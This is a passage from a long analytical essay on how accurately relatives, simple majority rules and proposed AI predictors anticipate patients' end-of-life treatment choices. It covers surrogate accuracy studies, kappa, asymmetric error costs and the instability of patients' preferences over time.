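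Real cases also differ from the described ones in ways that nobody thought to mention. Sudore and Fried give the example of a patient with lung cancer who has decided against a ventilator and then develops acute heart failure, which a short time on a ventilator could treat successfully. They add that terms such as "terminal" and "irreversible", common in directives, are hard for doctors and surrogates to apply to an actual patient. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* recounts a conversation in which a fit older woman declared that she would never want to be on machines. When asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she could return to her usual health, she became uncertain and looked almost panicked. One conversation can't show how common such reactions are, but a survey that stopped at her first answer would have recorded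 a firm refusal.

Surrogates also face many decisions the studies rarely cover. Sudore and Fried mention frequent hospital stays and repeated intravenous antibiotics for a patient with dementia who keeps getting pneumonia. Mrs. K's daughter has to choose among treatments like these. Over 90 percent of the scenarios studied concern staying alive on the treatment offered, so they give little evidence of how well she would do.

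Researchers could write more precise scenarios that state the chance of recovery and describe the life that would follow. But each added detail makes a scenario match fewer real patients, so a survey needs more scenarios. The 10 to 20 that Rid and Wendler planned could cover only a small part of what happens in a hospital, and a predictor would have to extrapolate to the rest.

### The claim that hypothetical and real decisions do not correlate

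In September 2025, after Starke's models were published, Truog and R. Sean Morrison argued that AI should never replace human surrogates in resuscitation decisions. Morrison, a palliative care physician and one of the three critics of advance care planning quoted above, told Belanger that decisions about hypothetical scenarios do not correlate with decisions people have to make in real time, and that better prediction cannot fix this. He and Truog also objected in their editorial that models like Starke's treat CPR as a yes-or-no choice regardless of the circumstances. Truog said his own choice might depend on what his children thought, the cost and the details of his prognosis.

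Morrison had explained the gap earlier in *Is Advance Care Planning of Any Value?* (The ASCO Post). He said people imagine they will decide simply and logically, but serious illness brings uncertainty and strong emotion. A patient may want to live long enough to see a particular event, or find that the fear of death feels different once death is near. He thinks people cannot account for these influences in advance.

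If he is right, a more capable model won't help, because a program that predicted every survey answer would also reproduce every difference between those answers and real decisions.

His evidence is weaker than his conclusion, however. Morrison, Meier and Arnold cite a review of 80 systematic reviews, covering some 1,600 articles, which found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. The five large trials, one of them with 12,479 residents of 360 nursing homes, were also disappointing. But the three also list eight steps needed for planning to work. The patient has to know what she would want in a hypothetical situation, and then somebody has to write it down, a doctor has to read it, and the hospital has to provide the care. If no doctor reads her directive, it will have no effect, even if it describes her later wishes exactly.

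To measure the correlation directly, researchers would have to record people's answers about an imagined illness and compare them with what the same people decided when they became ill. The planning trials instead compared patients who received planning with patients who didn't, so they didn't measure the correlation directly. The claim of no correlation is also hard to believe if taken literally. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood in a survey is far more likely than other people to refuse it in hospital. The evidence on misinformation and adaptation supports the more modest claim that hypothetical answers are an imperfect guide and that the size of the error varies by decision.

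*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* replies that human predictions face the same difficulty as AI ones. The finding that relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, a main argument for building predictors, also comes from the kind of hypothetical questions that Morrison distrusts. If answers to those questions tell us nothing about real decisions, we cannot use them to show that relatives predict badly.

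Relatives at the bedside have one advantage over a program trained on survey answers. S's husband can ask the doctors about her actual prognosis and reconsider, while the program will keep predicting survey answers. But relatives may not use this advantage well. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surveys overstate relatives' accuracy, because in a real emergency they have to take in complicated medical facts while stressed and grieving.

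### When the comparison between predictors is still fair

Defenders of the method can accept most of this, because they only need survey answers that are good enough to show which of two predictors is better. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone still shows which of two people is heavier.

Some arithmetic supports them. Let *a* be the share of survey answers that a predictor gets right, and *q* the share of those answers that match what people would really choose. For a yes-or-no decision, a predictor is right about the real choice if it matches an answer that was itself right, or misses one that was wrong. If the errors in the answers are unrelated to whether the predictor matched them, its accuracy on real choices is

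*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose 80 percent of survey answers match real choices (*q* = 0.8). A predictor that scores 75 percent on the survey would then be right about 65 percent of real choices, and one that scores 65 percent would be right about 59 percent. The gap narrows from ten points to six, but the better predictor stays ahead, as it does whenever *q* is above one half. If *q* were one half, every predictor would be right half the time and the survey would be useless for comparing them, so the defense depends on Morrison's literal claim being false.

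It also assumes that survey errors are unrelated to the predictors' successes, which can easily be false. Suppose that 65 of 100 people accept CPR in a survey, about the Swiss proportion, but 20 of these 65 accept it only because they overestimate the chance of survival and would refuse if they knew the odds. The other 80 people give the same answer they would give if informed. A program predicts acceptance for everyone. The relatives correctly predict the answers of 56 of the 80, and they know the misinformed 20 well enough to predict refusal for 15 of them.

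| Predictor | Survey answers matched | Informed choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 65 | 45 |
| Relatives | 61 | 71 |

The program scores four points higher than the relatives on the survey, although the relatives are 26 points better at predicting what people would choose if informed. Every time a relative predicted what someone would choose without a misconception, the survey scored the prediction as wrong.

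Survey error can also favor relatives. A husband may match his wife's answer because they both overestimate what CPR can do. A program designed to predict informed choices would do worse than him on the survey but might better predict what she would want once she knew the facts.

Hypothetical scenarios may have helped both sides of the comparison that Shalowitz and colleagues made in 2007, in which their rule and the patients' relatives each matched about 78 percent of answers on the same scenarios. The rule was based on earlier polls, including one in which 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If people refuse treatment more readily when answering such questions than they would in hospital, the rule had an advantage because the polls already reflected that tendency. The relatives had the advantage of making their predictions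 calmly, with no one's life at stake. Nobody knows which advantage was larger, so the tie is poor evidence that the rule and the relatives would be equally accurate about real decisions in hospital.

The defense works better when the predictors have similar knowledge. Frey and colleagues found no substantial differences in accuracy among surrogates chosen by the patients, surrogates assigned by law, and families deciding together. All three methods rely on relatives' knowledge of the patient rather than on a database of survey answers, so a misleading scenario would probably have affected them in much the same way.

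Researchers could change the survey to test whether its errors determine which predictor scores best. They could state the true odds of survival, give the chance of recovery as a number and offer comfort care as an alternative, then check whether the same predictor still scores best. If the ranking reverses, the original result depended on the wording or on what respondents believed. But rewording can't reproduce the fear or hope of a real emergency, so a ranking that stays the same could still be wrong in hospital.

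The choice of participants also limits the comparison. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician, told Belanger that hospitals would probably want to use these models for patients who cannot communicate and have no surrogate, while developers train them on what she calls "convenient ground truths". The standard study recruits each patient together with a relative, so it leaves out people who have no relative to take part with them. Comparing a program's accuracy with that of relatives is irrelevant for these patients, because the alternative to the program is a decision by doctors or a court.

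## How often relatives predict the patient's choice

When a patient has relatives, doctors usually ask one of them what the patient would want. Most proposals for a predictor start from the finding that relatives match patients' survey answers only about two-thirds of the time. It is hard to judge how poor that is without knowing how difficult the questions were and how well a stranger could have predicted the answers.

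### The 68 percent average

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, the 2006 review of 16 studies described earlier, found that surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice in 68 percent of 19,526 paired answers. The reviewers concluded that doctors can't justify relying on surrogates by pointing to their ability to predict what patients would choose.

The 68 percent average combines easy and hard scenarios. A year later, Shalowitz and colleagues looked again at a subset of the scenarios, many of which concerned the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and CPR. Surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time on these, so they must have been right less than 68 percent of the time on the others.

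Frey and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty directly by grouping their 24 scenarios according to how much the patients agreed with each other. In eight scenarios, more than two-thirds of the patients wanted treatment, and relatives predicted correctly about 85 percent of the time. In another eight, more than two-thirds refused treatment, and accuracy was 70 percent. In the remaining eight, which included one of the coma scenarios, patients were more evenly divided, so a correct prediction depended more on knowing the individual patient, and accuracy fell to 60 percent.

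Single studies vary even more. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) collects studies whose scenarios included dementia or another cognitive impairment. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Sulmasy, accuracy ranged from 57 to 81 percent across scenarios and averaged 67 percent. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs by Matheis-Kraft, it ranged from 17 to 97 percent and averaged 63 percent. A score of 17 percent is far worse than tossing a coin. If the question offered only yes and no, most of the surrogates must have made the same mistake about the patients' wishes.

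Across all the studies that reported percentages, Clayton and colleagues found a median accuracy of 71 percent, and about half of the results fell between 64 and 75 percent. This is close to the older average, but the median is a rough figure because it gives a study of 14 pairs as much weight as one of 401 and combines predictions of different things. Some studies asked whether the patient would want a feeding tube, others how much the patient valued not being a burden, and one whether the patient would accept a nursing home. Even two studies that used the same questionnaire about life support reported averages of 39 percent and about 74 percent. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, reviewed 25 studies and concluded that they generally find poor agreement between patients and surrogates, but that their methods are inconsistent and their results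 may not apply widely. Spalding recommends a standard set of scenarios.

One such inconsistency is how studies count "don't know" answers. Clayton and colleagues list two analyses by the same researcher, each with 2,750 couples. In one, 12 to 22 percent of spouses were wrong and another 11 to 16 percent were uncertain, so 62 to 77 percent were right. The other gives accuracies of 74 and 87 percent. Leaving the uncertain spouses out of the first analysis gives almost exactly the second pair of figures, since 62 out of 84 is 74 percent and 77 out of 89 is about 87 percent. The difference probably comes from the counting rather than from how well the spouses knew each other. The higher figures leave out relatives who can't give an answer, and a doctor who needs a decision tonight would want to know how many of them there are.

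Measured accuracy also depends on how many answers a question allows. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared the answers of 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland with those of their partners. In one part of the questionnaire, participants predicted on a four-point scale how important 11 wishes about the last six months of life were to their partner, such as being free of pain or not dying alone. On average they matched 5.1 of the 11 answers exactly (46 percent). When the researchers combined "important" with "very important", and combined the two lower ratings, the average rose to 8.6 (78 percent).

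### Why relatives get it wrong

A wife of 40 years might still get a third of her husband's answers wrong because she predicts what she would want for herself. Psychologists call this projection. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found it among couples in a long-running Wisconsin study, who were wrong about their spouses' preferences 13 percent of the time in a scenario of cognitive impairment and 26 percent of the time in one of physical pain. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical decisions for themselves, to make them on their partner's behalf, and to predict what the partner would do. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they had themselves.

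Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, studied surrogates who had wrongly predicted the choices of seriously ill hospital patients, and checked whether each wrong prediction matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. It did for 62.5 percent of the 144 surrogates who were wrong about CPR, and for 88.4 percent of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. If surrogates' wishes were evenly divided and unrelated to their predictions, about half would match by chance. By that comparison, the CPR result is only modest evidence that surrogates project their own wishes onto patients, while the other result is strong evidence.

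However, wanting something for the patient is not the same as wanting it for oneself. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making*, distinguish four perspectives that a surrogate can take:

- Egocentric: the surrogate chooses what suits the surrogate.
- Simulated: the surrogate works out what the patient would choose, as substituted judgment requires.
- Projected: the surrogate chooses what he or she would want in the patient's position.
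- Benevolent: the surrogate chooses what seems best for the patient, whatever the patient would say.

They propose that a surrogate facing a serious decision considers all four and gives each a weight that depends on such things as the surrogate's empathy, familiarity with the patient, and need to justify the choice to others.

In these terms, Marks and Arkes measured something closer to benevolence than to projection. A husband who wrongly predicts that his wife would want CPR may assume that she feels as he does about death, or he may know that she feels differently but be unable to give an answer that would let her die. Telling him more about her wishes could correct the first mistake but not the second.

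Projection also produces correct predictions, which a study of only wrong predictions would miss. If the spouses in 85 percent of couples would make the same choice for themselves, wives who reported their own wishes would be right about their husbands 85 percent of the time. Telling them to ignore their own feelings could make them less accurate, unless they had better evidence of what their husbands wanted.

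Some errors arise because patient and surrogate have different ideas of the illness. Clayton and colleagues describe a small experiment in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. All the surrogates who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. The size of the effect is unreliable because the experiment had only 14 pairs and three kinds of care to choose from. But a larger study in their review, with 235 pairs, also supports this explanation. Surrogates in that study were wrong more often when they and the patient disagreed about how good life with the illness would be.

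### Whether choosing or informing the surrogate helps

The 2006 review found that neither letting patients choose their surrogate nor having the two talk in advance improved accuracy. Both should help if relatives lack information, since patients could choose the person who knows them best.

Later studies mostly agree that surrogates chosen by the patient predict no better than others. In the Wisconsin study, spouses formally appointed as surrogates did no better than other surrogates. Frey and colleagues found that surrogates picked by the patient were right 68 percent of the time, and surrogates assigned by Swiss law 70 percent. In 41 percent of the families the two surrogates were the same person, so a large difference was unlikely. But a family member picked at random would have been right 67 percent of the time, which suggests that choosing carefully gains patients little accuracy. Patients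 may want something other than accuracy, though. When Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 in retirement homes how they would like others to decide for them, both groups ranked a surrogate of their own choice first.

Involving the whole family made little difference to average accuracy. Relatives first predicted the patient's answers alone, then discussed them until they agreed, which took some families as long as an hour and a half. The agreed predictions were 71 percent accurate, and a majority vote of the separate predictions was 72 percent accurate. Voting can correct errors only if relatives make different ones, and members of a family may share the same mistaken idea of the patient. But in the scenarios that divided patients most evenly, only the group methods did clearly better than chance at distinguishing patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. Knowledge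 of the individual matters most in these scenarios, so the advantage is worth testing in a larger study.

The evidence on discussion is more mixed. Sulmasy's 1994 study found surrogates more accurate if they had already discussed the patient's preferences. In his larger 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient and surrogate had talked in detail about end-of-life care. Neither result shows that the talking was responsible, because pairs who discuss dying may understand each other better in other ways. Several other studies, including the Wisconsin study, found no such link. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) tested 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and their chosen surrogates, and found that neither an advance directive nor a discussion of treatment affected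 accuracy.

A randomized trial is a better test, because chance decides which pairs have the discussion. One such trial, led by Smucker's coauthor Peter Ditto and published in 2001, also found that directives and discussion helped little. In Portugal, Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) studied 58 palliative care patients and their caregivers in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*. They assigned each pair either to talk through the patient's directive with a doctor or to have an ordinary consultation about symptoms. A month later, patients and caregivers in the first group agreed more than before on 8 of 12 questions, and those in the second group on 3. None of the changes was statistically significant. With 29 pairs in each group, only a very large improvement would have reached significance, so the trial can't rule out a smaller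 but still useful one.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. At some dialysis clinics, trained staff held a structured conversation with the patient and surrogate, typically lasting an hour, while other clinics gave their usual written information. Two weeks later, patients and surrogates separately considered two scenarios, one in which recovery was unlikely and one of advanced dementia. For each, they chose between continuing life-sustaining treatment, stopping it, and "I am not sure". The researchers counted a pair as agreeing only if the patient's and surrogate's definite answers matched in both scenarios.

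In the clinics with the structured conversation, the share of pairs who agreed rose from 42.4 to 61.0 percent. It also rose in the other clinics, from 39.0 to 50.3 percent, perhaps because the first questionnaire had prompted some pairs to talk. After adjusting for the starting levels, Song and colleagues found that the odds of agreement were 1.61 times as high with the structured conversation as without it.

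This shows that a conversation can bring two people's answers closer together, but not necessarily because the surrogate learned what the patient wanted. The patient may have adopted the surrogate's view, or two people who were unsure may have settled on an answer together. Some evidence suggests that patients do change their answers. *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a Swiss trial with 115 patients, found that fewer patients wanted resuscitation or were undecided six months after a planning session than in the comparison group. Surrogates or doctors also knew the patient's wishes more often, in 62 percent of cases against 30 percent. However, staff had recorded more of the patients' wishes about resuscitation, so some of that gain may have come from doctors reading the record.

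An hour with a trained guide probably improves relatives' accuracy a little, while families' own conversations seem to raise confidence more than accuracy. In a survey of Swiss partners by Meier and colleagues, more than 80 percent thought they knew each other's wishes rather well or very well. Those who thought so were right more often, but on average participants knew only 1.9 of their partner's 3 answers about treatment. Batteux and colleagues also report that discussion made people more confident but not necessarily more accurate. When a relative says "we talked about this," a doctor therefore has reason to ask exactly what the patient said.

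### What a stranger would score

Researchers often compare relatives' accuracy with random guessing, which is right half the time on any yes-or-no question, whatever patients want. Howard and colleagues, writing in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics*, compare surrogates' accuracy of 54 to 68 percent with this 50 percent baseline. The baseline is low, since anyone who knows what most patients want can do better.

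The majority baseline is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. If 70 percent of patients want a treatment, a stranger who always predicts yes will be right 70 percent of the time. The baseline rises to 95 percent if 95 percent of patients want it. The stranger needs a survey of what people want but no information about the individual patient.

Suppose that 70 of 100 patients want a treatment and 30 refuse it. Their surrogates also predict yes 70 times and no 30 times, and they are right about 68 patients, which matches the average in the 2006 review. The surrogates must then be right about 54 of the 70 patients who want treatment and 14 of the 30 who refuse it.

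| | Surrogates | Always predicting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 70 who want treatment | 54 | 70 |
| Right about the 30 who refuse it | 14 | 0 |
| Right overall | 68 | 70 |

The surrogates score two points below the majority baseline, yet they clearly know something, since they identify 14 of the people who would refuse.

Cohen's kappa is a measure designed to detect such knowledge. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept giving the same proportions of yes and no. In the example, patient and surrogate would both say yes by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of cases, and both say no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 58 percent. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

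κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The surrogates' kappa of 0.24 is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Martins and colleagues follow a widely used scale on which this counts as "fair", though the labels are only a convention.

Kappa shows whether a surrogate's answers carry information about the particular patient. Someone who predicts yes for every patient has a kappa of 0, because his answers don't distinguish one patient from another. Comparing the surrogate with the majority baseline shows whether following the surrogate would produce more correct decisions than giving everyone the usual treatment. A surrogate can have a kappa above 0 and still not beat the baseline, as in the example.

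Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the comparison group of the Portuguese trial, 28 of 29 patient-caregiver pairs (97 percent) agreed about whether the patient wanted effective pain relief, yet kappa was 0. This can happen when every caregiver says yes and a single patient says no. The caregivers were almost always right, but they showed no ability to recognize the exception. In the other group, every patient and caregiver said yes, so kappa could not be calculated. Reporting only kappa would make these caregivers look ignorant, and reporting only agreement would make them look perceptive, but the question was too easy to test how well they knew the patients' wishes.

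The Swiss couples can be compared with a stranger in the same way. Meier and colleagues asked about three treatment decisions and published how common each answer was: 94.6 percent would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity, 63.3 percent wanted CPR in their current health, and 59.1 percent would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. A stranger who always gave the most common answer would be right on about 2.2 of the 3 questions on average, compared with 1.9 for the partners. The comparison is slightly unfair to the partners, because only they could answer "don't know". Even so, there is no sign that living with the person helped more than knowing what Swiss people of that age usually want.

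### One rule for every patient

In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested the rule described earlier, which used only the chance of mental recovery and no information about individual patients. It was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates on the same scenarios.

The two scores are above the usual 68 percent because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They excluded scenarios that did not involve life-saving treatment, failed to describe the treatment or the likely result, or concerned states of health for which they had no public opinion data. Shalowitz and colleagues think that many of the remaining scenarios were easier than the excluded ones. This explanation is plausible because the families in Frey's study predicted best when patients agreed with each other. The rule's 78.5 percent and the surrogates' 68 percent come from different tests, so they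 can't be compared directly.

The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, so it can never beat the majority baseline. If 80 percent of patients refuse, the rule scores 80 percent by predicting refusal or 20 percent by predicting acceptance. It scored 78.5 percent, so the majority baseline on these scenarios was at least that high. The relatives, at 78.4 percent, did no better than a stranger who knew the most common answer to each question, and may have done worse.

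Smucker and colleagues had already compared surrogates with a simple model that predicted the most common preference for every patient. Their 401 patients said whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses, and the surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were no more accurate than the model. Frey and colleagues put the surrogates' accuracy at 74 percent and the model's at 75 percent.

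Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, followed older outpatients and their surrogates for two years. A model based on majority preferences predicted what patients wanted more accurately than their surrogates did, whether it used the majority preferences from the start of the study or those updated at the end. Adding the patient's age, gender and plans for future care did not change the result.

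Four treatments and nine illnesses make 36 combinations, but the model at first covered only 27 because Houts and colleagues included an item only if the preference for one answer reached a set threshold. If they also scored the surrogates on only these items, they tested the surrogates where a majority rule works best. A relative's knowledge of the patient could have helped more on the other nine. When a question splits patients in half, a majority model's expected accuracy is only 50 percent.

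These studies measure how much relatives add to the average accuracy of one-word predictions. They don't show that relatives are useless to a doctor. A stranger with a survey can say that most women of S's age would refuse tube feeding in a persistent vegetative state, but wouldn't know that S once argued with her mother about exactly this. Her husband does know, but that can improve his score on yes-or-no questions only if it changes his prediction.

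Replacing relatives with doctors would not obviously improve predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues report that in several studies physicians predicted patients' preferences less accurately than surrogates did.

### Patients with minority views

A predictor can be accurate on average and still always be wrong about the same people. About one Swiss person in twenty would not forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity. A predictor that assumes everyone would forgo it is right 94.6 percent of the time but wrong about all of these people. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has the same defect, since it fails to identify Americans who would want to be kept alive in a coma. They hoped that data on religion, culture and other traits would help to find such people.

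Relatives have a better chance than the majority prediction of recognizing an unusual patient. In the example of 100 patients above, they identified 14 of the 30 who would refuse treatment, or 47 percent, while the majority prediction identified none. Relatives do better when accuracy is calculated separately for patients who want treatment and patients who refuse it, and the two results are then averaged. They score 77 and 47 percent, for an average of 62, while the majority prediction scores 100 and 0 percent, for an average of 50.

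Doctors should not always trust a relative who reports an unusual wish. In the example, the surrogates predict refusal for 30 patients, but 16 of them want the treatment. A surrogate's prediction of refusal raises the chance of refusal from 30 percent to 47 percent, which is useful information, but the patient is still slightly more likely to want the treatment.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

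A doctor who acts on a prediction may treat a patient who would have refused, or withhold treatment from one who would have wanted it. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight, but patients may consider one worse, so the most likely choice is not always the best one to act on. How much worse that error is can also affect whether relatives or the majority prediction does better.

If doctors treated all of the same 100 patients, they would make 30 mistakes, all of them unwanted treatment. If they followed the surrogates instead, they would make 32 mistakes, treating 16 patients who didn't want treatment and failing to treat 16 who did.

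- If an unwanted treatment is twice as bad as a wrongly withheld one, treating everyone costs 30 × 2 = 60 points of harm, and following the surrogates costs 16 × 2 + 16 = 48. The surrogates are the better guide, despite their lower accuracy.
- If wrongly withholding treatment is twice as bad, treating everyone costs 30 points, and following the surrogates costs 16 + 16 × 2 = 48. The surrogates now do much more harm.

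The right weights for the two kinds of error depend on the decision. An unwanted week of antibiotics is a small wrong compared with the death of someone who wanted to live. But for a patient who would have found it degrading, years on a ventilator may be worse than dying. Unlike death, a mistaken decision to treat can often be reversed once the family knows more, though doctors and families sometimes find it harder to stop a treatment than not to start it. Researchers can't settle these questions by measuring accuracy, but they could report the two kinds of error separately so that others can apply their own weights.

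The few studies that examine the direction of errors suggest that relatives lean toward treatment. Frey and colleagues found that when individual surrogates and discussion groups were in doubt, they tended to infer that the patient wanted treatment. This helps explain why they were much more accurate in scenarios where most patients did want it. In 17 percent of the simulated family votes, the relatives were evenly split. Counting ties as refusals gave about 71 percent accuracy, while counting them as wishes for treatment gave 64 percent. This difference was larger than the difference between relying on one relative and relying on the whole family.

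Surrogates do not all err in the same direction. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 64 patient-surrogate pairs in which less planning was associated with Black surrogates predicting too little treatment and white surrogates predicting too much. If researchers averaged the two groups, these errors could partly cancel out and make surrogates appear unbiased. The study is small, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

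Relatives may also know what the patient wanted and decide otherwise. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, gave a nationally representative sample of Americans short descriptions of older hospital patients. They varied at random whether the patient had dementia and what the patient had asked for in advance. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, a summary of the experiment, puts the number of participants at 1,466 and gives the shares who would have followed the patient's instructions:

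| The patient had asked for | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Life-extending treatment | 68% | 92% |
| Comfort care | 89% | 77% |

Participants were more willing to let patients with dementia die against their wishes, and more willing to keep other patients alive against theirs. They had read what the patient wanted, so they were substituting their own judgment for the patient's rather than predicting badly. Tunney and Ziegler call this substitution the benevolent perspective. The participants were strangers to these imaginary patients, and a real daughter might feel more or less bound by her mother's instructions than they did. But in the standard accuracy study she only has to predict her mother's answer, so she counts as accurate even if she would then do something else.

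## Answers that change, and the limit they set on accuracy

Studies of relatives count a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the patient's answer, but patients sometimes change their answers. A man with heart failure may refuse a ventilator in January and accept one in June, and a daughter who predicts a refusal both times will be right once and wrong once. If many patients do this, nobody could predict every answer, and the relatives' average of 68 percent may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. How close depends on test-retest agreement, the share of people who give the same answer when asked the same question again, and on why the others change their answers.

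### Three reasons for a different answer

The man with heart failure might have changed his answer for any of these reasons:

- **Random variation.** He leans toward refusing and would refuse on most days, but his answer depends a little on how he slept and which words he noticed. If someone asked him again in July, he would probably refuse.
- **A real change of mind.** In April he spent four days on a ventilator and found it more bearable than he had feared. He now accepts it and will go on accepting it.
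- **A preference formed only when asked.** He had never thought about ventilators, and each time he worked out an answer from what the interviewer mentioned. In January she described the tube in his throat, and in June she described going home afterwards.

Researchers need more than two answers from him to tell the three cases apart. Random variation should appear even when the interviews are a few days apart, and it should be no greater when they are a year apart. Real changes should build up over time, follow events such as a stay in hospital, and last.

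Researchers can detect preferences formed on the spot by randomly varying how they ask the question. *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directives, study shows* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that a University of Pennsylvania team did this with advance directives and concluded that many patients construct their preferences for end-of-life care when they see the form. Patients whose form had a refusal of life support already selected were much less likely to choose life support than other patients, even after staff explained the default. Chance fluctuations in patients' answers can't explain this difference, because they would have affected both groups equally. It is also less clear that patients like these had a preference to predict.

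### How often patients change their answers

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) combined 25 studies of 5,711 patients. Researchers in each study asked patients at least twice about treatments, broader goals such as living longer or having less pain, or where they wanted to die. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at least once. The reviewers concluded that doctors should not rely on wishes recorded in advance and should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes.

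Earlier reviews had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The best known, by Auriemma and colleagues (2014), found that most people's preferences were stable, even when their health changed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts the share whose preferences changed at about 30 percent. According to Murali and colleagues, the earlier reviews found stability because their studies interviewed people only twice, a short time apart, while the newer studies interviewed them up to seven times.

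Some of the difference may also come from how the reviewers counted. When a study gave several figures, Murali and colleagues used the highest. If 20 percent of patients in a study changed their minds about CPR and 55 percent about feeding tubes, they would record 55 percent. But a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which would make change look rarer than it was.

The highest stability figures come from the Netherlands. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, sent questionnaires for six years to 5,726 people who had advance directives. Among those who had recently been through an event such as illness or bereavement, 97 to 98 percent said their preferences had stayed the same or become stronger.

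But the questionnaire asked people whether their views had changed and didn't compare what they wanted from one year to the next, so anyone who had forgotten an earlier view could honestly report no change. The participants also belonged to either an association campaigning for a right to die or a Christian one, both with firm positions on the end of life. In the right-to-die association, 6 to 10 percent amended their directive or wrote a new one in each period, although fewer than 2 percent said their views had changed. Some of these amendments may have been practical, such as naming a different surrogate.

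People can be poor judges of how stable their own preferences are. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) studied frail older people in London. They found that some people expected their preferences to stay the same but gave changing answers on the questionnaires, while others expected their preferences to change but they didn't.

The London study also shows how much the stability of answers depends on the form of the question. The 82 participants had a median age of 84 and had recently been acutely ill. Three times over six months, they rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4, including living longer, being comfortable and staying out of hospital, and said which mattered most. If a shift of one point counts as stable, 61 percent of participants gave stable ratings for living longer, and at least 80 percent did for each of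 the other aims. Yet 82 percent of those who answered more than once changed which aim they put first.

These results are compatible. If a woman gives comfort, independence and supporting her family the same top rating, her first choice among them can change even when her values hardly do. Her answer to a yes-or-no question about treatment can change in the same way. If her reasons for and against a ventilator are almost equally strong, a small shift will reverse her answer.

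Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different*, studied people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked 52 adults in Sweden, most of them retired and in good health, to pick the ten things that would matter most to them at the end of life. Participants chose from 37 printed cards and could add their own. When participants repeated the exercise 5.5 to 12 months later, a median of 60 percent of the cards reappeared. Picking ten of the 37 at random would repeat about 27 percent, but that baseline is too low because almost everyone chooses certain cards, such as freedom from pain. Participants' reasons seemed more stable than their cards, and someone could give the same reason for a different card. This finding comes mainly from a close reading of interviews with 12 people. If it holds more widely, a predictor that correctly modeled a person's reasons could still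 score lower when she expressed them through a different choice.

A population's preferences can also be more stable than those of the people in it. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues compared older Americans' answers in 2012 and 2018 and found that national preferences had changed little. That could happen even if a third of people had changed their minds, as long as equal numbers moved in each direction. A predictor that gives everyone the most common answer needs only the national figures to stay stable, while a personalized one also needs the individual's preferences to stay stable.

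Evidence is limited for many of the patients who most need a prediction. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 40 relevant studies of older people but little research on those over 80 or from ethnic minorities. In the 20 studies that recorded race or ethnicity, 89 percent of participants were white.

### Why more interviews find more change

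Part of the disagreement between the reviews is arithmetic. Suppose that at every repeat interview each patient has a 15 percent chance of giving a different answer from last time, whatever happened before. The share who have changed at least once after *n* interviews is

1 − 0.85^(*n* − 1).

This gives 15 percent after two interviews, 28 percent after three, 39 percent after four and 62 percent after seven. A researcher would call the same patients stable after two interviews but unstable after seven.

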